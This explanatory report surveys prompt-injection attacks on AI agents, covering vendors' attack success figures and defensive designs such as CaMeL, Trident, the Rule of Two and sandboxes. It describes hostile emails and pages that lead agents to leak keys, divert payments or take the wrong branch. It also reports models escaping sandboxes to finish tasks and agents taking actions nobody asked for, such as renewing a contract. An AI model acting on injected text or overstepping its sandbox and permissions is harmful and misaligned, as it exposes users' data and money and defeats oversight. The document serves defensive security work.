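OpenAI has not published an experiment that explains the gap, but the two tests differ in ways that probably matter. In a direct attack, the conflicting instructions arrive in separately labelled messages, which OpenAI trains its models to rank, with the developer's above the user's. The model can often settle the conflict by following the higher-ranking message.

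A tool result also has a low rank, but the agent can't ignore it because it contains the information the user wanted. The model therefore has to decide, sentence by sentence, which parts of a page should affect its work and how. An agent reads many tool results during a task, and each one gives an attacker another opportunity.

The similarity between training and testing may also have contributed. The direct test used an updated version of environments OpenAI had built to test instruction ranking, and the indirect scenarios resembled those of the outside competition.

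OpenAI needed a stronger attacker because its older tests alone would have made the problem look almost solved. GPT-5.1 had resisted 64.9% of known attacks through connectors, and all three versions of GPT-5.6 resisted at least 99.9%.

### GPT-6 Astra, dots and Claude Opus 5

OpenAI's dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

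Gray Swan, which builds red-teaming tools and runs public attack contests, provided an outside check using 1,810 attacks from its contests in the first months of 2026. The attacks covered coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for Sol.

Repeated attempts explain only part of the difference between Astra's 0.21% and its 8.5%. If the attempts were independent, a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would lead to at least one successful attack in 15 attempts at most about 3% of the time. The rest must come from differences in the attacks, the scenarios or the scoring. People may have found weaknesses that GPT-Red had not, but the published figures can't confirm this. Contestants in Gray Swan's test also wrote their attacks months before Astra's release and could not revise them,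 so attackers who could study Astra itself might do better.

OpenAI tested dots further because they read so many incoming messages. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attack emails made a dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert a payment. In a second test, GPT-Red repeatedly refined a single email, using the dot's responses as feedback. It made 2,638 valid attempts in 100 separate chains, and none succeeded.

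These are strong results, but they do not show that the risk is zero. Attempts within a chain build on one another, so it is safer to base the estimate on the 100 chains than on the 2,638 attempts. With no successes in 100 chains, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% per chain, at 95% confidence.

Human red-teamers were more successful. They tried to hijack dots or extract data, often by impersonating colleagues or online services. Dots resisted attacks through attachments and generally did not send data to outside addresses, but early testing exposed problems with how they handled sensitive information and when they asked for approval. OpenAI changed the rules for when dots ask for approval and found that this fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It launched dots while still working on some known vulnerabilities, reasoning that the attacks usually needed a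 lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce.

Anthropic reports even lower rates for Claude Opus 5, although it has released newer models since. Anthropic wrote that, among its tests of agents' safety, Opus 5 improved most in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Two other Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, scored 2.6% and 2.8%. The true rate in browsers could still be about 2%, because 129 scenarios is a small sample, and the Gray Swan result shows that attacks on Opus 5 still work in other settings.

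Less evidence is available on Google's agents. VentureBeat reported that Google's system card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute attack success rates, so buyers depend on outside tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes one such test, in which models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had attack success rates as high as 92%.

### One model in different settings

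An agent's security depends heavily on what it is doing. VentureBeat reported that 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The same model did very well at protecting an email assistant's secrets in a public challenge. The assistant's instructions forbade it to reveal credentials or run commands in response to anything in an email. Willison (2026), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, noted that about 6,000 attempts had failed. Contestants in an open challenge may be less skilled or less patient than Anthropic's testers, and this assistant had a narrower job than an agent that controls a whole computer.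 Either result alone would be a very poor guide to how the model performs in the other setting.

An attacker's knowledge also matters. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated, adaptive attacker on OpenClaw, the agent that users install themselves. The attacker had up to three attempts at each of 576 cases, in settings such as email, travel booking and databases. It succeeded in 32% of cases when OpenClaw ran on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, 23% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21% on GPT-5.4 and 17% on Claude Haiku 5.5. The study's simplest fixed attack never succeeded on any of the four models. The agents still completed 87% to 92% of their users' tasks while under attack.

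A smaller test involved agents that operated a screen. The attacker succeeded against Qwen3.5-Plus in 16 of 24 cases (67%), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 85%. It succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had extra screening for suspicious screenshots, in only four. But Sonnet completed just 42% of its users' tasks, which shows why security and usefulness need separate scores. The researchers suspect that the screening interrupted legitimate work.

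In these tests, the attacker could study how the agent handled the same task it was going to attack. The success rate dropped to 3.7% when Rong and colleagues changed the user's goal and made the attacker rely on what it had learned earlier, and to 2.8% when they assigned tasks at random. A real attacker seldom knows what a stranger will ask an agent to do, so these lower figures may better reflect the danger from mass attacks. But attackers can easily guess some common requests, such as going through the morning's email.

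### Why makers' rates cannot be compared

Operator's 23%, Claude for Chrome's 11.2%, Sol's 3.77% and Opus 5's zero are not evidence that each product was safer than the one before, because the makers measured different things. Operator's figure is a share of scenarios chosen because earlier versions had failed them. Sol's is an average over all of an automated attacker's attempts. Sol's second published rate, 27.0%, is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. Both figures for Sol are correct, so a company could quote the lower one to make its product look safer.

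The attackers also have different levels of access. GPT-Red can query its target and sometimes sees everything the target did in response, while most contestants can't see a model's reasoning. Some of the companies' figures describe a model alone, and others include monitors and filters, which lowered the figure for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. Tests also define a successful attack differently. One may count any visit to a suspicious link, while another requires that stolen data reach the attacker.

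Gray Swan's test is the closest to a fair comparison, with Opus 5 scoring 2.0% and Astra 8.5%, both after 15 attempts. That is some evidence in Anthropic's favour, but the two companies may not have used the same set of attacks or equivalent safeguards. The origin of the attacks could also skew the result, because an attack that contestants developed against one company's model may work better on that company's next model than on a rival's.

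Comparisons within a single test are more reliable because they remove most of these differences. Astra was much harder to fool than Sol when OpenAI ran the same attacks on both. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with and without safeguards, the improved safeguards helped far more than the older ones did.

### From one encounter to many

Even a low success rate per attack can create a high risk over months of use. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time the agent encounters hostile content, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per encounter and 100 encounters, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

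If the maker cuts the chance per encounter to 0.1%, the total risk over 100 encounters falls to about 10%, but it returns to 63% after 1,000 encounters. A tenfold increase in the hostile content an agent encounters therefore largely cancels out a tenfold improvement in the model. Such an increase could happen when someone switches from an agent they start by hand to one that monitors their inbox continuously.

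Real encounters are unlikely to be independent. An agent that has resisted a particular email will often resist it again, and some situations are much easier to exploit than others. In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder reported, attacks had success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Attacks evidently succeeded early in some scenarios and failed all 100 times in others. A formula that assumes independence therefore exaggerates the risk from repeated attacks of similar kinds.

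It can also understate the risk. If attackers learn from each failure, their chance of success rises over time, and a rate measured on first attempts is too low.

Dependence also matters when millions of people use the same model. If an attacker sends one email to a million agents and each has a 1% chance of being fooled, the expected number of victims is 10,000 whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if the agents tend to react alike, the email might fool hardly any of them or a very large number. An attacker can test an email on their own copy of the agent first and send it only if it works.

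None of these experiments measures how often real agents encounter hostile content, so they can't be used to estimate an ordinary user's yearly risk. They also can't rule out a rare successful attack. For that reason, Willison advises against deploying an agent where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, although he is impressed by how hard recent models are to fool. Preventing such damage requires limits that hold even when an attack has fooled the model.

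## Why filtering is not enough, and designs that separate instructions from data

A filter or a better-trained model makes prompt injection less likely to succeed, but neither can guarantee that the next attack will fail. Several research groups have therefore designed agents in which hostile text, however convincing, can't add actions to the plan. In tests, these designs stop almost every attack, but they usually complete fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. They do worst when the agent has to read something before it knows what to do.

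### No boundary inside the model

Security engineers have faced a similar problem in SQL injection attacks. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. An attacker types part of a command into an ordinary field, such as a search box, and a badly written site passes it to the database, which runs it.

Programmers can prevent this by having the site send the database a fixed command with gaps in it and, separately, the visitor's text to fill them. The database then treats that text as a value to store or look up, whatever it contains, and never runs it.

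In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C explains why this remedy doesn't carry over to language models. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and parts of words) and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can make attacks harder by putting labels around a web page or training the model to give the user's words priority. But the model processes the labels as more text, and training changes what a model tends to do without making any response impossible.

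David C thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely to work and limit the harm when it does.

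A filter that screens text before it reaches the agent has the same difficulty. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, an email from "the new accountant" may contain nothing to show that the company has no new accountant.

Filters still help, and Anthropic's improved safeguards made attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 much less successful. But in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. He considers 95% a failing grade in security, since an adaptive attacker will search for the other 5%.

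### Could a better model be enough?

Without a boundary between instructions and data, nobody can guarantee how a model will behave, but attackers won't necessarily fool it often. People have no such boundary either, and employers still trust cashiers with money even though cashiers hear customers' orders and con artists' stories through the same ears.

A drive-through worker who hears a burger order followed by a demand for the contents of the cash drawer will usually refuse the demand. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) explain that the worker knows what customers normally ask for and who is entitled to give which instructions, and can stop and fetch a manager when something feels wrong. They argue that language models reduce all this context to similarities between texts, and that developers have trained the models to be confident and eager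 to please. In January 2026, they judged models far more gullible than people.

That judgement now looks too harsh for the best models. Later that year, OpenAI's dots resisted every attack email from GPT-Red. Schneier and Raghavan also call prompt injection unsolvable, then say that nobody knows whether an immune model is possible. These claims are hard to reconcile, and the second is better supported. As they point out, overconfidence and eagerness to please are results of training, and developers can change how they train models.

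OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says using one won't always be feasible or affordable. In October 2025 its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the goal was for people to be able to trust its agent with their browser as they would trust a very competent, security-aware colleague. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) replied that he would lend a friend his signed-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it. Nobody can hold an AI system accountable in that way.

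The published results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 include no comparison with human assistants reading the same emails, so we can't tell from them whether models are already harder to fool than careful people. Even if they are, careful people still make mistakes, and models may too. An email that fools one copy of a model may also fool many others, while a con artist has to start again with each human assistant. Employers don't rely on human judgement alone either, which is why a bank limits how much one teller can pay out.

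### Designing for an agent that gets fooled

OpenAI's March 2026 proposal takes this idea from customer service. A support worker can issue refunds and gift cards, and some customers will lie to get them. The company gives the worker rules to follow, but its software also flags suspicious emails and caps the refunds each customer can receive, so a customer who deceives the worker still can't get refunds above the cap. OpenAI recommends that developers work out what limits a person would need in the agent's job, then build those limits around the agent.

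Such limits are deterministic: ordinary code enforces them the same way every time, whatever the model produces. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to find the most consequential thing an agent can finish before it needs another independent decision. This might be writing a bad draft if the agent can draft emails but not send them, or emptying an account if it can also make payments.

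David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can send you an email but can't search your mailbox, so an agent shouldn't be able to search it while it processes the stranger's email.

Limits can still stop an attack at several points after a prompt injection succeeds, because the attacker usually needs more than one success. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as the first step in a sequence that can include gaining more privileges, persisting into later sessions and spreading to other systems.

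### Three checks on an inbox assistant

Suppose a user tells an agent to summarise their inbox and reply to anything that needs an answer. Developers can use several methods to work out where this request is dangerous.

Source-sink analysis, which OpenAI applied to the ShadowLeak attack, traces each path from text that an attacker could influence (a source) to an action that could do harm (a sink). The sources here are the incoming messages, their attachments and any web page the agent opens. The sinks include sending a reply and, as in ShadowLeak, visiting a web address. A developer can limit each path separately. For instance, the main danger in replying to a stranger is that the reply might contain something from another person's email, so the developer could let the agent reply only to the original sender and draw only on that conversation.

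Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quicker test, but only for data theft. An agent is exposed if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Access to a mailbox meets the first two conditions, because a mailbox holds private messages and anyone can send mail to it. The ability to reply meets the third. An agent that only writes summaries meets just the first two, as long as it can't load web pages or images. Even then, a link in the summary could send stolen data out if the user clicked it.

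The trifecta does not cover attacks that cause harm without stealing data. For example, OpenAI's automated attacker made an agent send its user's resignation to their chief executive.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such cases by widening the third property. It says that, in any one session, an agent should have at most two of these:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy input
- [B] it has access to private data or sensitive systems
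- [C] it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example by having a person approve its actions.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, whose job is almost the same as the inbox task. Removing [A] means it reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. Removing [B] means it can't access the user's real mailbox, which is fine for testing but useless to the user. To restrict [C], Meta suggests letting it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. A user who wants the agent to answer strangers therefore has to check its drafts.

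Meta admits that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that the rule is a poor fit for background work, where approval requests can be disruptive or ineffective. About ten months later, it launched Muse, which works in the background and can send email if the user permits it. With that permission, Muse has all three properties, so Meta's rule calls for supervision.

These checks find dangerous combinations of abilities, but the usual remedy is to remove an ability or add human review. Another approach keeps all the abilities and prevents untrusted text from determining how the agent uses them.

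### Two models, only one of which can act

Willison proposed such a design in April 2023 and called it the dual LLM (large language model) pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools.

Ordinary software passes results between the two models. In the inbox task, the quarantined model summarises a message, and the software stores the summary under a label. The privileged model can tell the software to show the user that summary without reading it itself. If a message tells the agent to forward the whole mailbox, only the quarantined model reads that instruction, and it can't forward anything.

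Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a weakness in this design in 2025. Suppose a user wants to send Bob a document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the two details, fetch the document and send it. But if an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The agent then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a formal analysis, finding that separating the two models stops injected actions but not injected values that the plan later uses.

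### CaMeL step by step

The same researchers, led by Edoardo Debenedetti, designed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) to fix this. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the design using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
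2. A piece of ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches a tag recording where the email came from and who may read it. These tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which must answer with an email address. The interpreter tags the answer as coming from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that examines the proposed action, its details and their tags. If the address is one the user trusts, the message goes out. Otherwise, the system can block it or ask the user.

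An attacker who controls the email can still make the quarantined model return a false address. But they can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before the interpreter fetched the email. The false address also carries a tag that shows its origin, so the policy can catch it.

For each message in the inbox task, the program could get a summary and a draft reply from the quarantined model, then send the reply to the message's sender. A policy could block any reply containing information that the sender isn't allowed to read. A hostile message might still produce a bad reply to its own author, but the policy would block a reply that quotes somebody else's email.

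### What the protection costs

*Trident* (2026), which introduces a later design, also reports a rerun of the AgentDojo benchmark on two models from 2025, with and without CaMeL.

| | GPT-4.1, no defence | GPT-4.1 with CaMeL | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no defence | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attacker | 82.5% | 42.3% | 86.6% | 46.4% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 56.9% | 46.4% | 86.8% | 50.8% |
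| Attack success rate | 34.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average cost per run | $0.012 | $0.034 | $0.053 | $0.076 |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but it roughly halved the number of tasks the agents completed when there was no attacker. It nearly tripled the cost with GPT-4.1 and raised it by about 40% with Sonnet. An earlier test in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a similar overhead with GPT-4o, where the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

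In the Sonnet columns, CaMeL lowered task success by 40 percentage points with no measurable gain in security, because the undefended agent already resisted every attack. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance. On a harder benchmark built by the same team, 12.9% of attacks on Sonnet succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with CaMeL.

Filters also look good when they are tested against a fixed set of attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that a filter called the Sanitizer was roughly as secure as earlier defences on the AgentDojo benchmark, or more so, and used far fewer input tokens than CaMeL. But on a benchmark like this, a filter that happens to catch every listed attack can score as well on security as a design that rules out a whole class of attacks.

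In a second rerun, reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed only 29.9% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attacker, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. CaMeL may lose less task success in a finished product than the two reruns suggest. Both come from teams presenting competing designs, and in *Trident*'s rerun a blocked action ended the run, whereas a product could ask the user.

The policies also seem to account for much of the loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks halves when its policy checks are turned on. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested an extended CaMeL without such policies and found that the loss tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones.

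### When the agent has to read before it can plan

A plan written in advance works for "send Bob a reminder" but not for "take care of what the caterer's email asks for", because the privileged model would have to write the plan without seeing the email. *Trident* tests this kind of request with a benchmark called ReplanInject. In 43 of its 45 tasks, part of the plan depends on untrusted content.

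CaMeL completed only 7.4% of these tasks with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Sonnet 4.5, even with no attacker. Across all 1,215 GPT-4.1 runs, most of which included an attack, it completed the task in 116. In 574 runs, the policy blocked an action that contained nothing from the attacker, only because the action depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

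The Trident system instead lets a little information from untrusted text reach its planning model. The planning model never reads the text itself, but it can send a quarantined model questions with a fixed list of possible answers. A third model writes the policies from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. Ordinary software checks what each model produces.

In *Trident*'s main example, the user's manager has forwarded an invoice from a caterer. The planner can ask whether the email contains an invoice and which of three approved vendors sent it. These questions have 2 × 3 = 6 possible combinations of answers, so the attacker can use them to steer the planner in at most six ways. The system measures this influence in bits, counting 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer and log₂ *k* bits for a choice among *k* options, for a total here of about 2.58. It also counts feedback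 that an attacker could influence, such as whether an action failed. If answers are limited to β bits and feedback to σ bits, and everything else about the run stays the same, the attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action.

The amount due and the draft reply stay sealed, so the planner can use them but never reads them. The software takes the caterer's account number from the company's own vendor records and rejects any account number that appears in the email.

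The mathematical limit is loose in practice. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, depending on the model. Even 24 bits allow nearly 17 million courses of action. The researchers set the limits too high to affect the results, which they credit to the sealed text, the policies and the user's review.

Those results are much better than CaMeL's. Trident completed between 54% and 74% of ReplanInject tasks under attack, depending on the model. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, and at most 4.8% of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything. Trident asked for approval about once per task. Each run cost $0.10 to $0.24, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent.

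It did less well when the content determined which actions to take, completing 22% to 41% of those tasks. The hardest requests were ones like "do what this email says". If the user approved everything, 14% to 28% of attacks on these requests succeeded. No policy can always separate the sender's instructions from an attacker's when the user has asked the agent to follow whatever the email contains.

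*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes measuring these designs by how often the agent needs a person, as well as by how many tasks it completes, since enforced limits let it take safe actions without asking. *Flowsh* (2026) applies this idea to agents that type commands into a computer. It tracks where information flows and asks the user only about risky actions, such as those that might leak confidential data or overwrite protected files. In tests where the agent could not ask anyone, no attack succeeded, even when the attacker had full control of the model's output.

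### Agents that use a screen

A screen-operating agent is harder to protect this way because it normally looks at the display before each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial solution. A planner writes the whole plan, including alternatives for what the agent might encounter, before any model looks at the screen. A quarantined model then looks at the screen and answers narrow questions, such as where a button is or whether a login page is open. Its answers determine which of the planned alternatives the agent follows.

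These plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. About half of each plan consisted of alternatives that never ran.

The researchers report that the method retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark. For that figure, a task counted as completed if any of five attempts worked. With one attempt per task, the protected agent completed 28% of the same 109 tasks. It used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The models were from 2025, and the researchers expect better planners to improve the results. For now, the loss is too large for most consumer products.

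CaMeL's policies are also hard to apply to actions on a screen. A policy can check the address in an instruction to send an email, but an instruction to click at a certain point could mean logging in, deleting a file or buying something. Foerster and colleagues therefore tested their agent without policies.

This left it open to what the researchers call branch steering. The attacker can't add a step to the plan but can deceive the model that looks at the screen, so that the agent takes the wrong branch. In one demonstration, the attacker controlled an advertisement on a web page. While looking for a cookie notice to dismiss, the agent clicked the advertisement instead and ended up on the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, but neither reliably stopped these attacks.

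### What the designs guarantee

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted content can't add an action to the plan. Untrusted content can still influence which of the planned branches the agent takes and supply values for the planned actions. Each action must also satisfy any policies that have been set. The guarantee depends on the interpreter and the tags working correctly, not on how well the quarantined model resists injected instructions.

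Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tagging of secrets. CaMeL tags a value as secret when a secret causes the program to change it. Suppose a program changes a value only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the value stays the same and gets no tag, although anyone who sees it can infer that the balance is high. An attacker would struggle to exploit this because the trusted model writes the program, but CaMeL's protection of secrets is still incomplete. Garby and colleagues built an agent on an interpreter whose security properties they proved with the proof checker Lean. The agent resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on banking tasks, and it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when CaMeL ran without its policies.

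Combining several secure agents can also create a vulnerability. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a main agent delegated work to two others, with CaMeL protecting each one. An attacker controlled a record in a database of job applicants. The main agent correctly treated the record as untrusted, but then included a summary of it in its instructions to the messaging agent, which trusted those instructions as if they came from a user. The messaging agent sent the applicants' details to the colleague the user had named and also to an outside address.

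The researchers closed this gap with a method that sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the new method. The gap therefore let few attacks through in that test.

Even when the design works as intended, it can let wrong values through. In *Trident*'s caterer example, the policy requires that the money go to a vendor on file and caps the payment at $5,000. But the amount comes from the email, so the agent could still pay a false invoice for $4,900. The design also can't prevent a misleading summary, because showing the user a summary involves no action for a policy to block.

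Someone also has to write the policies. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation, and Willison doubts that ordinary users could do it, since he finds writing such rules difficult himself after two decades of work on application security. Software can do part of this work. When Trident ran with generic rules instead of hand-written ones, it completed 52.5% of tasks under attack, down from 54.2%, and asked for approval slightly more often.

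*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a step to CaMeL that checks every path through a program for policy violations before any of it runs. If a policy requires confirmation before a certain action and some path skips the confirmation, the software sends that path back to the planning model to fix. This prevents the agent from stopping halfway through a task with some actions already taken. The method may reject some safe plans, and CaMeL still has to check details that become known only while the program runs.

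Even a carefully written policy may not capture what the user wanted. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so that its work can continue. No attacker is involved, but the renewal signs a new contract that nobody asked for. A policy that checks only vendors and amounts could still allow the payment.

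When no rule settles the matter, these systems usually ask the user, and CaMeL's creators warn that people get tired of being asked. Willison points out that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing attack in 2025 while jet-lagged. *Trident* estimates that if users wrongly approved one in ten of the requests that showed an attacker's action, at most 0.6% of the attacks in its ReplanInject runs would have succeeded. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, since the experiments involved no real users.

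## Sandboxes, sign-ins and automatic checks in current products

Makers of personal agents now run them on isolated computers, keep users' passwords away from the model, and have a second model check risky actions. These measures make it harder for a hijacked agent to reach a user's files or learn their passwords. They help much less once the agent has signed in to an account, because the user has usually authorised it to do what an attacker would want.

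Most public information about these protections comes from the makers' own help pages, announcements and engineering posts. These sources are good evidence of how a company intends its product to work, but not of how often its checks miss attacks or whether the released product matches the description. Some makers publish very little even about the design. Willison (2026) complained in May that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust those sandboxes. He made an exception for Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which he called fantastic.

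### What a sandbox contains

A sandbox can restrict which files, programs and network connections an agent can use. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, uses a virtual machine on the user's computer as its sandbox. Code that the agent runs there can see only a folder the user has chosen and Claude's own settings folder. Access to the files can be read only, read and change, or read and change without deleting. Other rules limit where the code can send data. The user's passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine, so the code can't leak them.

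These limits apply however convincing an attack is. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving the company's coding agent, Claude Code, instructions that included sending out secret access keys. The agent sent the keys in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences against prompt injection didn't help, because they depend on what the user wants and the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network could have prevented the leak.

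A sandbox can also make an agent less annoying to use. Claude Code originally asked permission every time it changed a file or used the network. After Anthropic added a sandbox where the agent could work freely, permission prompts fell by 84%.

Isolation causes practical problems. The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside the virtual machine, so when the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user fix it. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and left only code execution inside. Isolation also hid Cowork's activity from the security software that employers install on staff computers. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring. Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, with each session in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers.

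Sandboxes can fail too. Anthropic has disclosed that its models sometimes escaped one to finish a task. In its experience, well-established isolation software held up, and most weaknesses were in components the company had written itself.

### Why a sandbox can't protect a signed-in account

A user's mailbox is usually on a mail provider's servers, outside the sandbox, so the sandbox has to let the agent connect to them. If a hostile email tricks the agent into forwarding a private message, the sandbox allows the request because it goes to a permitted address. The provider accepts it because it includes a valid key and the account is allowed to forward mail.

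Anthropic learned of a similar problem in Cowork from an outside report. The agent needed access to Anthropic's servers to work, so a malicious file in the user's folder could make it upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The data got out even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic had treated its list of permitted addresses as a list of safe destinations, but it now treats each entry as permission to use every function at that address.

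Anthropic fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carry the key issued to the user's own session, which blocks the attacker's account. Email is harder to protect this way because a mail agent is supposed to send messages from the user's account to other people. A rule would have to specify which recipients and contents are acceptable. Restricting the agent to known contacts would prevent many leaks, but the agent could no longer reply to a new customer.

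### Muse's virtual machine and the dots' workspace

Meta said Muse's virtual machine holds both the agent and the user's data, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. If the isolation works, a hijacked Muse should have no direct route to another customer's data or to files on its user's phone. But the virtual machine can't prevent Muse from misusing its own user's data, which it needs to be useful. The user's safety therefore depends on what Muse is allowed to send out and which accounts it can change.

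OpenAI's dots have a similar workspace. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that a dot's owner can open its cloud computer at any time to see what it is doing. A dot can connect to more than 4,000 applications. With permission, it can also work on its owner's laptop, which makes it more useful but removes much of the protection of a separate computer.

OpenAI restricts dots further when they work without being asked. A dot with no assigned task looks for ways to help. It can then read its owner's connected applications but can't send messages or change anything in them. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. The restriction is a minor inconvenience here, because a user who wants the invoice sent can say so.

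Read-only access can still be dangerous. The ShadowLeak attack leaked data without changing anything in the user's mailbox. A dot that can read mail and visit websites needs protection against the same kind of leak, even when it can't send mail.

An always-on agent also keeps information from one task to the next. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry group of AI developers, warns that an attacker can plant false information or instructions in an agent's memory that influence the agent long after the original source is gone. A permanent workspace isn't cleared at the end of each session, as a temporary sandbox is. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that users currently can't view or delete individual dot memories.

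### The check before a dot acts

Before a dot acts, a check separate from the model that runs it helps decide whether the action is safe, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Riley reports that this check, called auto-review, applies to actions that could affect a user's accounts or share information. A monitoring system can also pause or stop a dot if it detects a safety problem.

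A separate check can catch a mistake that the main model missed, even while the user is asleep. But the published design doesn't include a figure for how often auto-review approves harmful actions, and OpenAI's attack tests of dots don't measure this check's effect separately.

Claude Code's "auto mode" has a comparable check, in which a second model decides which of the agent's commands can run without asking the user. According to figures published by Anthropic, it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user asked for. These figures concern a coding agent's own excesses, so they can't be applied directly to attacks on dots. They suggest that an automatic check can remove many interruptions while blocking little harmless work, but will miss some harmful actions. Anthropic recommends using its check inside a sandbox, not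 as a substitute for one.

### Chrome's limits on websites

A browser agent poses a different problem, because the user may already be signed in to dozens of websites in the same browser. In December 2025, Google described how it planned to limit the agent in Chrome to websites relevant to its task.

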